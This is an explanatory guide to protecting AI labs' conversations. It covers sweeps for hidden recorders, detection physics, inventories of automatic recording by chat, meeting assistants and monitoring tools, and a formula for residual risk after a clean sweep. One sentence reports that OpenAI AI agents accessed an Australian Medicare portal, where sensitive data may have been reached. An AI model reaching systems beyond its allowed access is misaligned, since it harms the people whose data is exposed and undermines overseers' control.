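# Recording Conversations in AI Labs: Ruling Out Hidden Devices and Choosing Between Automatic and Voluntary Logs

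## What a lab records, what others may record, and why both matter

An AI lab is a company or research group, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds large AI models. Much of a lab's work happens in conversation. Researchers use meetings, video calls and chat channels to compare training methods, and managers use them to decide when to release a model and what to tell a government about it. Software transcribes some of these conversations and people take minutes of others, but some leave no record. Occasionally an outsider or a disloyal employee records a conversation without the lab's knowledge.

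A lab must therefore judge whether anyone is secretly recording its conversations and decide which conversations to record itself. These problems overlap because a spy can steal any record the lab makes, and a spy who can read the lab's transcripts has little need for a hidden microphone.

### What is sensitive in a lab's conversations

The most obvious secrets are unpublished research methods, usually called *algorithmic secrets*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, says they matter because whoever holds them may be able to train a powerful model with fewer resources or give a model new abilities. Labs increasingly keep such insights to themselves for commercial reasons. The agenda also says that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Weights are stored in large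 files on guarded servers, but a researcher can explain a training method to a colleague in a few minutes, and an eavesdropper would hear the same explanation.

Employees also discuss plans for coming models in these conversations. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's designs from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, so the discussions alone were enough to expose those details.

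Labs also discuss security weaknesses, sometimes in other people's systems. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A recording of the researchers' meetings on the problem could reveal the findings, methods and dates.

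In the same episode, the companies consulted US officials closely on what to disclose and when. Foreign governments may want to know about such contacts, and about the companies' contacts with their own officials. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a court filing about the engineer whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room. The filing alleges that the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

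Safety findings are harder to classify, because outsiders have a stronger claim to hear about them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that the matter involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI evidently treats at least some of what it learns about the safety of its models as confidential.

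### Why AI labs attract spies

A rival that steals a lab's methods saves itself years of work and a great deal of computing. A state gains more than money, because governments now treat AI as a strategic asset. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and concludes that labs face threats from nation states which no single company can handle alone. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that they could profit if people follow their advice.

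Thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of such firms. The paper also suggests that many similar thefts have never become public, though it infers this from information about the companies' security rather than from a count of cases.

The labs' own spending supports this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tented spaces and turnstiles. It also found that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that watch its own staff. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects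 more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

People disagree about how well the labs defend themselves. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, five people familiar with OpenAI said staff had warned for years about lax controls, and some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One person said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026, which suggests both that it takes the problem seriously and that it had a lot to fix.

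### Three questions that people confuse

Anyone responsible for a lab's conversations has to answer three separate questions:

- Is someone recording us without permission?
- What do our own systems record?
- What should we record?

A lab has to search to find unauthorised recording. It is usually looking for covert devices, which are recorders or transmitters placed in a room without the permission of the people responsible for it. An organised search of a room for these devices is called a sweep, and it results in a judgement of how likely it is that a device is present. To learn what its own systems record, a lab has to make an inventory of what its call software, chat channels, door readers and AI assistants capture. The lab then has to decide what it *should* record by weighing the benefits and drawbacks, since neither a search nor an inventory can settle that question.

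A manager can mistake a search for hidden devices for a check on what the lab itself records. Suppose a security team sweeps a boardroom, finds no device and reports that nobody is recording the board. If the conferencing unit on the wall sends a transcript of every meeting to a shared folder, the report is wrong, although the sweep was sound. In 2023, a thief stole details from OpenAI's own messaging system, so even the best sweep for devices would have missed the theft.

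People also confuse an inventory of what a lab records with a decision about what it should record. Many labs never decide whether to keep chat messages. The software keeps them by default, and after a few years people treat the default as a policy. An inventory shows a lab what it has been keeping, but not whether keeping it was wise.

### One meeting and its records

An imagined meeting can introduce a few terms that recur in this subject. A test has revealed a dangerous ability in a new model, and five researchers meet to decide whether to postpone it. Three are in a room and two join by video.

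A *content record* preserves what people said or wrote, in audio, a transcript or a stored message. An *event log* records that something happened, with details such as who, when, where and which file, but not what anyone said or wrote. The transcript of the Tuesday discussion is a content record, and the door reader's list of badges and times is an event log.

The other distinction is between *automatic recording*, which runs by default, and *voluntary recording*, which exists only if a participant chooses to make or keep it. The two distinctions are independent, so the meeting can produce four kinds of record.

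| | Automatic | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Content record** | The call software transcribes the discussion, because the lab has switched on transcription for every meeting | One researcher types minutes and saves them |
| **Event log** | The door reader stores the time at which each badge opened the door | The chair notes in a register who attended and when |

Some records don't fit neatly into the table's categories. A calendar entry is an event log, but a title like "Delay launch: dangerous test result" reveals most of what a transcript would. A researcher chooses to type a chat message, but the software stores it without any further choice by the researcher, so the storage is automatic under these definitions. A recording that starts by itself also counts as automatic, even if participants can switch it off.

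An *insider* is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. In the example, one of the five researchers could pass the transcript to a competitor, and so could an engineer who missed the meeting but can open the folder where the transcripts are stored. Good locks do little to stop either of them, because both are allowed in. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that, after the arrest at OpenAI, researchers concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

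### Why a useful record is also a dangerous one

Suppose the five researchers decide to release the model on time, and six months later it causes harm. The lab's board, a regulator or a court will want to know who had seen the test result, who argued for delay and who made the decision. Unless they have a transcript or honest minutes to check, they will have to rely on the memories of people who have strong reason to remember events in their own favour.

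Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a single record can matter. Musk, who donated about $38 million of OpenAI's earliest funding, sued the company and its founders over its turn from a nonprofit towards a business. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had kept private notes, which the judge quoted in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial. In November 2017, after a meeting at which Brockman and Sam Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a kind of for-profit company with a social mission.) No witness could have recalled that thought so exactly more than eight years later.

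The notes were a voluntary content record that both served accountability and exposed their author. They did not settle the case. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that Musk would struggle to prove fraud unless someone had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary. So a record can show what a person was thinking, and embarrass them immediately, but still leave the legal question open. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the parties put emails, diary entries and text messages into evidence at the trial, and that people turned texts between Altman and a former executive into memes and parody songs.

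Records can get out through theft as well as through the courts, and labs keep many that thieves could target. OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace chat service, though it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Conversations with AI assistants are also at risk. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Such accounts normally hold their owners' past chats. Employees can also leak records they are allowed to open.

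An archive's size protects it less now that AI can search it. AsiaOne noted that OpenAI stored most of its code in one dense, complicated repository, which may have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now search that much material. Likewise, ten thousand hours of recorded meetings would once have been too much for a spy to listen to, but an AI model can now transcribe them and pick out the few minutes about an unreleased model. The lab's own investigators benefit just as much, so easier search makes a large archive both more valuable and more damaging to lose.

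### What "ruled out" can mean

Security staff often report that they have ruled something out. These claims vary widely in strength, as the Tuesday meeting can illustrate.

The strongest claim is that a recording was impossible. If camera footage shows someone planting a recorder on Thursday, and the recorder was not in the room earlier, it cannot have captured Tuesday's meeting. Such a claim depends on a fact about time, place or physics, and is only as reliable as the lab's evidence for that fact. It also tends to be narrow. The Thursday date rules out only that recorder, and another could have been in the room on Tuesday.

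More often, a lab can honestly claim only that a recording was *very unlikely*. Even if the lab controlled access to the room, a competent team swept it that morning, and the participants left their phones outside, a device could still have been there. "Very unlikely" is therefore an estimate, and whoever gives it should be able to list what it depends on, including how often such a sweep misses a device.

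The weakest claim is that nobody found anything, since it doesn't show whether they searched for a day with good instruments or glanced under the table. The Star reported that after the 2023 theft, OpenAI's executives saw no threat to national security because they believed the thief was a private person with "no known ties" to another state. The reliability of that belief depends on how hard anyone had looked for such ties, and OpenAI had not informed the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency.

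Investigators sometimes cannot rule something out because the evidence no longer exists. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing 'sensitive' safety data* (2026) describes an incident, examined by the firm Asymmetric Security, in which AI agents from OpenAI had accessed a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Some accounts involved had expired after 48 hours and part of the data was no longer available, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive information. Similarly, a lab that keeps no log of who entered a room will find it hard to get beyond "not found" when it later discovers a device there.

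A lab that claims to have ruled something out should therefore state the limits of that claim. Hardly any lab could defend the claim "Nobody recorded the meeting", because it covers every phone, laptop and wall unit in the room, as well as any colleagues who joined by video. "The sweep on Tuesday morning found no transmitter in the room" is a much narrower claim that someone else can check.

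## Listing the recording a lab already does

A lab cannot promise anyone an unrecorded conversation until it knows what its own recorders capture. Few managers know this, because several departments run the recorders. IT manages chat and video calls, facilities manages door readers and cameras, the security team monitors laptops, and employees bring their own phones and sign up for transcription services. An inventory lists each recorder as a row in one table.

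### How to compile the inventory

Each row lists what the recorder captures, whether it starts by itself, where the data goes, who can read it, and the *retention period*, which is how long the lab or its supplier keeps a record before deleting it. It also helps to note who can switch the recorder off and when someone last checked the row.

Whoever compiles the list can find the recorders by asking each department which systems it runs, then comparing the answers with software invoices and the list of outside apps that employees have connected to their work accounts. Someone should also go into the meeting room and list every object that has a microphone or a camera. The answers should come from current settings, because a written policy may not match them.

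A rehearsal will catch many of the remaining mistakes. A few employees hold a dummy meeting, say a made-up phrase, press "recording off" and say a different one. The next day an administrator searches the lab's chat, mail, files and transcripts for both phrases. If the second phrase turns up, something kept recording. This test misses copies on a supplier's servers or an employee's own phone, so the lab has to rely on contracts and trust for those.

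### Chat and email

Chat and email software stores every message automatically, along with its sender and time. The main copy is on the provider's servers or the lab's own, and participants' laptops and phones often hold copies too. Members of a channel can read its messages, and so can some administrators. An administrator can usually set a retention period for chat, but if nobody does, messages may stay for years. Email is harder to delete because each recipient has a copy and can forward it outside the lab.

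AI agents now read chat too. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an always-on agent that follows Slack conversations and learns about the company from them, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* (Constantin, 2026). Employees also connect assistants themselves. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many people there link their ChatGPT to Slack.

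Some companies encourage staff to put more into chat for this reason. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, argues for keeping conversations and decisions in open channels so that the whole company can use the knowledge in them. This is a good way to run many businesses, but it exposes an AI lab's conversations to theft, as happened with OpenAI's staff forum in 2023.

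The chat row should therefore list every connected agent as a reader. The compiler should also check whether an employee outside a private channel can learn its contents by asking an agent.

### Video calls and AI meeting assistants

A video-call recording contains the participants' voices and faces, whatever they share on screen and sometimes the typed chat. The host usually starts it manually, though an administrator can often set every call to record automatically. The file goes to online storage or to the host's laptop, where the lab's deletion schedule may not apply. The host and administrators can normally open it, as can anyone with the link if the host shares one.

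An AI meeting assistant does more with the same sound. It may appear on the call as an extra participant or run unseen inside the call software. Products differ, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The assistant finds the meeting in an employee's calendar and joins it, or the employee starts it by hand.
2. It sends the audio to its supplier's servers.
3. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into text, and the assistant labels each passage with a speaker and a time.
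4. A language model reads the transcript and writes a summary and a list of tasks.
5. The software links the text to calendar entries and notes and indexes it. A search for a project's name will then find every meeting in which someone mentioned it.
6. The assistant shares the results, often with everyone on the invitation.

Writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, Thomas and Pregasen (2026) point out in *AI Meeting Assistants* that a meeting that once existed only in people's memories may now exist as a recording, a transcript, a summary, a task list and an AI analysis. A court could order the company to produce any of them, and they may contradict one another. Deleting the audio doesn't delete the summary in somebody's inbox. Thomas and Pregasen recommend short default retention periods with automatic deletion.

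The supplier may keep material as well. Contracts often separate a customer's content, such as transcripts, from *usage data*, such as who used the tool and when. Thomas and Pregasen explain that a company can own its transcript while the supplier has a licence to train models on it. Even usage data can reveal how often people meet and who talks to whom. For example, a rival could guess a lot from the times alone if a lab's safety team suddenly began meeting its chief executive every evening.

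It is easy to be wrong about who can read a recording. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at a New Jersey engineering firm, lost her job during a remote meeting in February 2025. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes how the firm's assistant, Fireflies.ai, went on transcribing after she left the call and then sent her the transcript. In it, a former colleague hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her colleagues evidently thought the conversation was private once she had left, but the assistant still had her on its list of recipients.

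Clifford Chance also reports that a US court treated another supplier, Otter.ai, as a third-party eavesdropper because it had used customers' meetings for its own commercial purposes. A lab should list such a supplier as a reader of the transcript, whatever the legal consequences.

Assistants are also starting to act during meetings. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Meetings, which starts on tasks while people are still talking, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Workplace Features To Take On Microsoft and Google* (2026). If an assistant drafts a document ten minutes into a call, the draft remains even if someone stops the assistant at twenty minutes.

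### Workplace chatbots and agents

An engineer who asks a chatbot for help may paste in code, test results and half-formed ideas. The provider typically stores these with the chatbot's answers, for a period that depends on the customer's plan and settings. If the chatbot can also act as an agent, another log may list the files it opened and the commands it ran.

Employers have several ways to read these chats, though employees may assume that nobody else does. Anthropic gives large organisations that use Claude a usage dashboard and two data connections for other software. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* distinguishes the two connections, the Analytics API and the Compliance API. The Analytics API supplies figures on use and cost. Security and legal teams can use the Compliance API to audit chats and files, according to Worklytics' *Track your LLM Usage*.

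In autumn 2026 Anthropic added a tool called smart reports. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* explains that an administrator chooses a team, a period within the last 28 days and some questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts them by type of work and calculates what each type cost. The administrator can open one-paragraph summaries of individual sessions and download the whole report.

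Anthropic's tool is off until an owner of the organisation's account turns it on. Reports show "User" in place of a name unless the owner has allowed viewers to reveal names, and the system logs each time a viewer does so. Claude does not summarise sessions that it recognises as touching on restricted topics, which include health, union activity, whistleblower reports and feelings about a named person. Employers cannot switch that rule off. Anthropic tells employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

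Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, argues that managers can use the reports to watch how efficient their workers seem. Wilkins also doubts that the anonymity will hold, because people easily identified the participants in an earlier Anthropic dataset that was supposed to be anonymous.

The doubt about anonymity is reasonable for small teams. If only one member of a team works on a particular training method, a summary of a session about that method identifies that person. The protection for whistleblowers also depends on Claude recognising what a session is about. Still, the Compliance API exposes employees more than the summaries do, because it gives access to the chats themselves.

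Smart reports change who can read what the lab already has, though they record nothing new. An owner who turns them on today can presumably get summaries of chats from earlier in the month, when employees had no reason to expect their chats to be summarized. A downloaded report is also a new copy that can outlast the original chats.

### Laptop monitoring and Meta's programme

Many employers install software on work laptops to catch theft and malicious programs. The software starts when the laptop does and reports to a server that the security team runs. Often it keeps only an event log of files copied, programs opened and sites visited. Some products also record keystrokes or take screenshots, which are content records.

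In April 2026, Meta began collecting this kind of material for a different purpose, to build agents that could do office work on their own. It told US employees that it was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on their computers. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the tool would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes the internal announcement, in which Meta explained that AI models were good at coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

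The tool ran only on approved work apps and websites, but these included Gmail. When employees worried about their private email, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that it might be best not to check it on a work computer. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth also told them they could not opt out on a company laptop. Privacy and labour laws kept Meta from running the programme in Europe.

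Employees feared that the tool would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some thought they were training their own replacements. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting. He said that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that nobody was using the data for surveillance or to track performance. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the concessions that followed in June. Any employee could now pause the tool for 30 minutes. Full exemptions were open only to remote workers with poor bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information and those who had trouble keeping a laptop charged. According to heise online's *After protests*, collection resumed automatically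 after a pause, and employees had to apply for an exemption.

On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could open data from the programme. The warning covered 45,000 database tables, and WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that these included private conversations, transcriptions, performance data and the full text of prompts to AI systems. According to Quartz (2026), one employee said the data included tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed anything improperly, and it paused the programme that day. The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard reported that Meta had said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not explained what it had done with the data.

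A tool like this can copy what the other recorders hold, so restricting a private channel to six people achieves little if a table elsewhere contains everything they typed into it. Meta had also told employees that the tool had privacy safeguards, so whoever compiles the list should not rely on a designer's description to fill in the "who can read it" column. A better check is to log in with an ordinary employee's account and try to open the data.

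Quartz reported that the tool was still collecting data from some users on the afternoon Meta paused the programme, and Meta acknowledged that a full shutdown would take time. An inventory should therefore include the time the last machine stopped recording, which may be well after a manager gave the order.

### Door badges, cameras and personal devices

A door reader runs constantly and sends its event log to a system that the facilities or security team controls. That team decides how long to keep the log. The log can be wrong about who was in a room, since one person can hold the door for another.

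Cameras vary more. A security camera usually runs all the time and sends its footage to a recorder, where guards can view it. The recorder often overwrites the oldest footage after some weeks. The camera on a meeting-room screen may switch on only for calls. The compiler should check each camera for a microphone, because one that records sound in a meeting room makes a content record of what people say there.

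Berkeley Lab, a research institution in California, has written guidance on cameras and other recording devices. It applies to staff and guests, whoever owns the device, and sorts devices by use into physical security, science, other operational needs and incidental personal use. Where possible, each device should have only one of these uses, so a camera that shows an experiment to distant collaborators should not also serve as a security camera. Staff should put up a notice where they are recording, give a contact for any device whose owner is not obvious, and consider switching a device off if someone asks. They may not use recording devices, hidden or visible, to investigate suspected wrongdoing, and only a designated group can approve technology for an investigation.

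An AI lab could adopt the rule about single uses almost unchanged. If a camera has one purpose, the lab can more easily fill in the inventory, including who needs the footage and for how long. Much of the rest of the guidance is too loose for a room where people discuss secrets. It is explicitly not policy, and many of its instructions include "if possible" or "consider". Berkeley Lab wrote it mainly to protect people's privacy while letting scientists use cameras freely, whereas an AI lab must also worry about theft.

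Phones and wearables are the hardest rows to complete. A phone can record sound, video or a call, and the file may go straight to its owner's private online account, where the lab cannot see it or set a retention period. Clifford Chance warn that employees can now buy smart glasses and AI notetakers shaped like tie-clips and credit cards. The accurate entry in most columns for personal devices is "unknown", and the lab's main control is to keep them out of the room.

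### A completed inventory for one meeting

The example is again the Tuesday meeting of five researchers, three in a room and two on video. It starts at 10:00, and at 10:20 the chair presses "recording off" in the call software. The settings and retention periods below are invented.

| Recorder | What it captures | Starts by itself? | Where the data goes | Who can read it | Retention period | After 10:20 |
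|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call recording | Voices, faces, shared screens | Yes | Lab's online storage | Invitees, IT administrators | 90 days | Stops |
| Call transcript | Speech as text, with names | Yes | Shared team folder | Whole research team | 1 year | Stays on, because it has a separate switch |
| One remote researcher's AI meeting assistant | Speech, summary, task list | Yes, from the calendar | Supplier's servers, then email | Supplier, all invitees | No limit set | Stays on |
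| Chat and email | Messages that participants type | Yes | Chat and email providers | Recipients, administrators, a connected AI agent | No limit set | Stays on |
| Workplace chatbot | Questions, pasted files, answers | Stores whatever an employee enters | Chatbot provider | The employee, compliance staff | 1 year | Stays on |
| Laptop monitoring | Keystrokes, occasional screenshots | Yes | Security team's server | Security team | 30 days | Stays on |
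| Door reader | Badge and time | Yes | Facilities system | Facilities and security teams | 1 year | Stays on |
| Corridor camera | Pictures of people entering, no sound | Yes | Security office | Guards | 30 days | Stays on |
| Phones and watches | Anything from nothing to full audio | Unknown | Owner's device or account | Owner, perhaps a supplier | Unknown | Unknown |

The button stopped one recorder out of nine. It also deleted nothing, so the first twenty minutes are still in the lab's storage.

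The transcript and the meeting assistant matter most because both are still capturing every word. The chair can turn off transcription, ask the remote researcher to remove the assistant from the call, and then check the participant list to confirm it has left. The three people in the room can close their laptops and leave their phones outside. That is harder for the two on video, who need a device to take part. The door reader and the corridor camera can stay on, since neither captures speech and the lab may later want to know who was there.

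After all this, the chair still cannot promise that the conversation is unrecorded. The chair can tell the group that the recording, transcript and assistant are off and that there are no phones in the room, but also that the two people on video are using laptops that are still monitored, in rooms nobody has checked.

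## Searching for hidden devices and judging a clean search

An inventory covers the recorders a lab knows about. To find hidden ones, the lab needs a sweep, which governments call technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM). If the sweep finds nothing, the lab still has to judge how likely it is that the sweep missed a device.

### What a sweep team does

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2024) describes several services for the department's headquarters. The most thorough is a survey, which examines the whole area technically, physically and visually. An inspection covers only specific concerns, such as new furniture, new equipment or building work. An in-conference inspection checks a room before, during and sometimes after a sensitive meeting, usually because the group is too large for a secure room. A lab that pays for a sweep should find out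 which of these it is getting, since an inspection of new furniture doesn't cover the rest of the room.

The department forbids staff to discuss a sweep in the room where it will happen. An eavesdropper who heard about it could switch off a hidden device, which would make it "infinitely more difficult to detect". During the sweep, staff leave their computers on and keep working. Anyone with a question for the technician writes it on paper.

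In Britain, the National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping sweeps rooms for the government. FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* explains that the teams also check the room's boundaries and whether its users follow rules such as leaving phones outside. Without those controls, somebody could bring in a device soon after the team leaves.

### Physical search and radio survey

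A physical search is slow, but it can find a device that emits nothing. The team examines furniture, fittings and equipment for suspicious objects, places that could conceal a device, and signs that somebody has disturbed the room. Some teams also use a thermal camera. The *TSCM Services Description* (2018) from ComSec LLC, a company that sells sweeps, describes scanning switches, outlets, thermostats and suspended ceilings for signs that somebody has installed or removed something.

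How much a search can rule out depends on the team's time and access. A team that doesn't open the conferencing unit, for example, won't know what is inside it. Regular users of the room can help, because they may notice a new power strip that a visiting technician would assume belongs there. FCDO Services' *What to do if you suspect your organisation is being targeted* warns that hidden devices are "harder than ever" to find and advises staff to look out for physical changes in their workplace.

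In a radio survey, a technician tunes a receiver across a wide range of frequencies and plots the strength of each signal. Most signals in an office are harmless, so the technician spends much of the survey identifying the expected ones and tracing the rest. The survey can find a device only if it is transmitting at the time on a frequency the receiver covers, so it misses a transmitter that is dormant or has a dead battery.

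Researchers have also built systems that detect hidden cameras and microphones from their wireless traffic. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of research on identifying electronic devices, describes some that take less than a minute and one that takes up to an hour. Lumos, one of the systems in the survey, can locate a device to within 1.5 metres. All of these systems work only if the device is using a wireless connection.

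### Why a recorder that only stores sound is hard to find

A hidden recorder can save sound to its own memory without a wireless connection, which leaves no transmission for a radio survey to pick up. Zhou, Ji and colleagues explain in *DeHiREC* that the microphone itself only measures vibrations in the air and sends nothing out. Most of these recorders also run on batteries, so they leave no trace in the power line.

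Recorders give off a little radiation by accident, as all electronics do when the current inside them changes. Much of it comes from the analogue-to-digital converter, which turns the microphone's voltage into numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that this radiation forms peaks across the radio spectrum, evenly spaced at the frequency of the converter's internal clock.

Some loudspeakers and earphones produce similar peaks, so the researchers' detection system, also called DeHiREC, works in two steps. It looks for the peaks, then transmits a radio signal that disturbs the current in a working converter. If the peaks change in response, the system reports a recorder. This takes about four seconds. Because the radiation is so faint, the maximum range was between 15 and 55 centimetres, depending on the recorder, and a technician in the middle of the room would detect nothing.

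Researchers have detected hidden cameras at longer ranges. A camera has to process its images in memory before it stores or sends them, and *Eye of Sauron* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) used the radiation from that memory to detect wireless, wired and offline spy cameras. *SpyDir* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective range of up to 3.6 metres for a handheld antenna array that finds hidden cameras by their stray radiation. A lab shouldn't assume that a camera detector will also find sound recorders.

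### Finding electronics that are switched off

A sweep team can look for a device that isn't running with a *non-linear junction detector*. It exploits a property of semiconductors, the materials in diodes and transistors. Mazzaro, Gallagher and colleagues (2020), in *Back-to-Back Diplexers for Nonlinear Junction Detection*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe how it works:

1. The detector transmits a radio wave at one frequency, f.
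2. Most materials reflect the wave at the same frequency.
3. A semiconductor junction distorts the wave and also sends back energy at 2f, 3f and so on.
4. A receiver tuned to those higher frequencies picks up the energy, which suggests that electronics are nearby.

The new frequencies appear because part of the junction's response depends on the square of the incoming wave. If the wave is cos(2πft), its square is ½ + ½cos(4πft), and the second term is a wave at twice the original frequency. The device doesn't need power for this to happen, so the method can reveal a recorder that is switched off or a transmitter with a dead battery.

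The returning signal is extremely weak. Mazzaro and colleagues report that a detector transmitting one watt typically gets back less than a hundred-billionth of a watt at 2f from three metres away. The detector can also give false alarms. Its own amplifier produces some energy at 2f, and any that the filters don't remove can bounce off ordinary objects and look like a hidden circuit. *Non-Linear junction detectors*, an experimental study of their performance, reports that corroded metal can also set off the detector.

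The detector also can't distinguish a covert device from legitimate electronics. A conferencing unit will set it off whether or not somebody has tampered with the unit, so the detector is most useful on things that should contain no electronics, such as a wooden table or a plain wall.

### Checking wires and networked equipment

Eavesdroppers can also send sound along a building's cables. *The TSCM Inspection Process* (Murray, 2025) lists sound carried along direct wiring or over power lines among the threats a sweep should cover. A technician can test power outlets, telephone cables and other wiring for signals that don't belong there. These tests can find a device that sends sound along a cable, but not a battery-powered recorder that isn't connected to one.

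Searching networked equipment takes different skills, because an attacker may be able to turn a legitimate microphone into a covert one by changing its software. The microphone would look normal and might send sound over its usual network. Searchers have to examine its settings, software and connections to find the change. The Department of Defense's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2014) tells US defence organisations to give qualified sweep staff access to their networks, with full administrator privileges on the systems involved.

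An AI lab may hesitate to give an outside company that much access, because the sweep team could use it to steal from the lab. The lab could instead have its own engineers check the equipment while the technicians watch. If nobody checks it, the sweep report should say so.

### The carving in the ambassador's study

On 4 August 1945, a Soviet youth organisation gave Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of the ambassador's residence for seven years. The carving contained a listening device designed by Leon Theremin, which Americans later called "The Thing".

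The device had no battery and no active electronic parts, only a thin membrane connected to a small antenna. Soviet agents aimed a radio signal at the building from outside. Voices in the study made the membrane vibrate, which altered the signal the antenna sent back. The agents recovered the speech from this signal. When they turned their transmitter off, the device emitted nothing.

In 1952 American technicians searched the residence while the new ambassador, George Kennan, pretended to dictate to his secretary in the study. The listeners turned on their signal to hear him, and the technicians traced it to the carving.

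A radio survey done while nobody was listening would have missed The Thing. A junction detector might have missed it too, since the device contained no semiconductors. A technician could have found it by opening the carving, but that would have meant suspecting a gift that had hung on the wall for years. The U.S. Department of Energy now requires staff in its protected areas to submit gifts from foreign contacts for inspection, including those with no electrical parts.

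### How likely is a device after a clean sweep?

The answer depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the room contained a device before the sweep, and *d* the detection rate, the chance that the sweep finds a device if one is there. As an illustration, take p = 5% and d = 80%, and imagine 10,000 rooms with the same risk:

- 500 rooms contain a device, and 9,500 do not.
- The team finds 400 of the devices and misses 100.
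- The team gives a clean report on 9,600 rooms, made up of the 9,500 empty ones and the 100 where it missed a device.

The chance that a room with a clean report contains a device is 100 in 9,600, or about 1%.

The general formula follows the same steps. The chance that a room has a device and the team misses it is p(1 − d). The chance of a clean report is p(1 − d) plus the chance that the room was empty, 1 − p, which adds up to 1 − pd. Dividing the first by the second gives

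**chance of a device after a clean sweep = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

The formula assumes that the team investigates every false alarm, so an empty room always gets a clean report. The table shows how the result changes with other invented values.

| Chance of a device before the sweep | d = 50% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

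A good sweep of a high-risk room can leave about as much risk as a poor sweep of a low-risk one. For example, a room with a 20% chance of containing a device is still slightly more likely to contain one after a clean sweep that detects 95% of devices than a room that started at 5% is after a clean sweep that detects 80%.

A lab can't measure p directly, so it has to estimate it from who has had access to the room, whether anything there has changed, and whether outsiders seem to know things that people said only in that room. After prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recorder at OpenAI, a leading lab would find it hard to justify a figure near zero. If two managers disagree about p, they can try both figures in the formula and see whether their decision would change.

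### Why repeating the same sweep may add little

Suppose the team comes back the next day and again finds nothing. If each sweep had an independent 80% chance of finding a device, the second would find 80 of the 100 devices that the first missed. That would leave devices in 20 of the 9,520 rooms with two clean reports, or about 0.2%.

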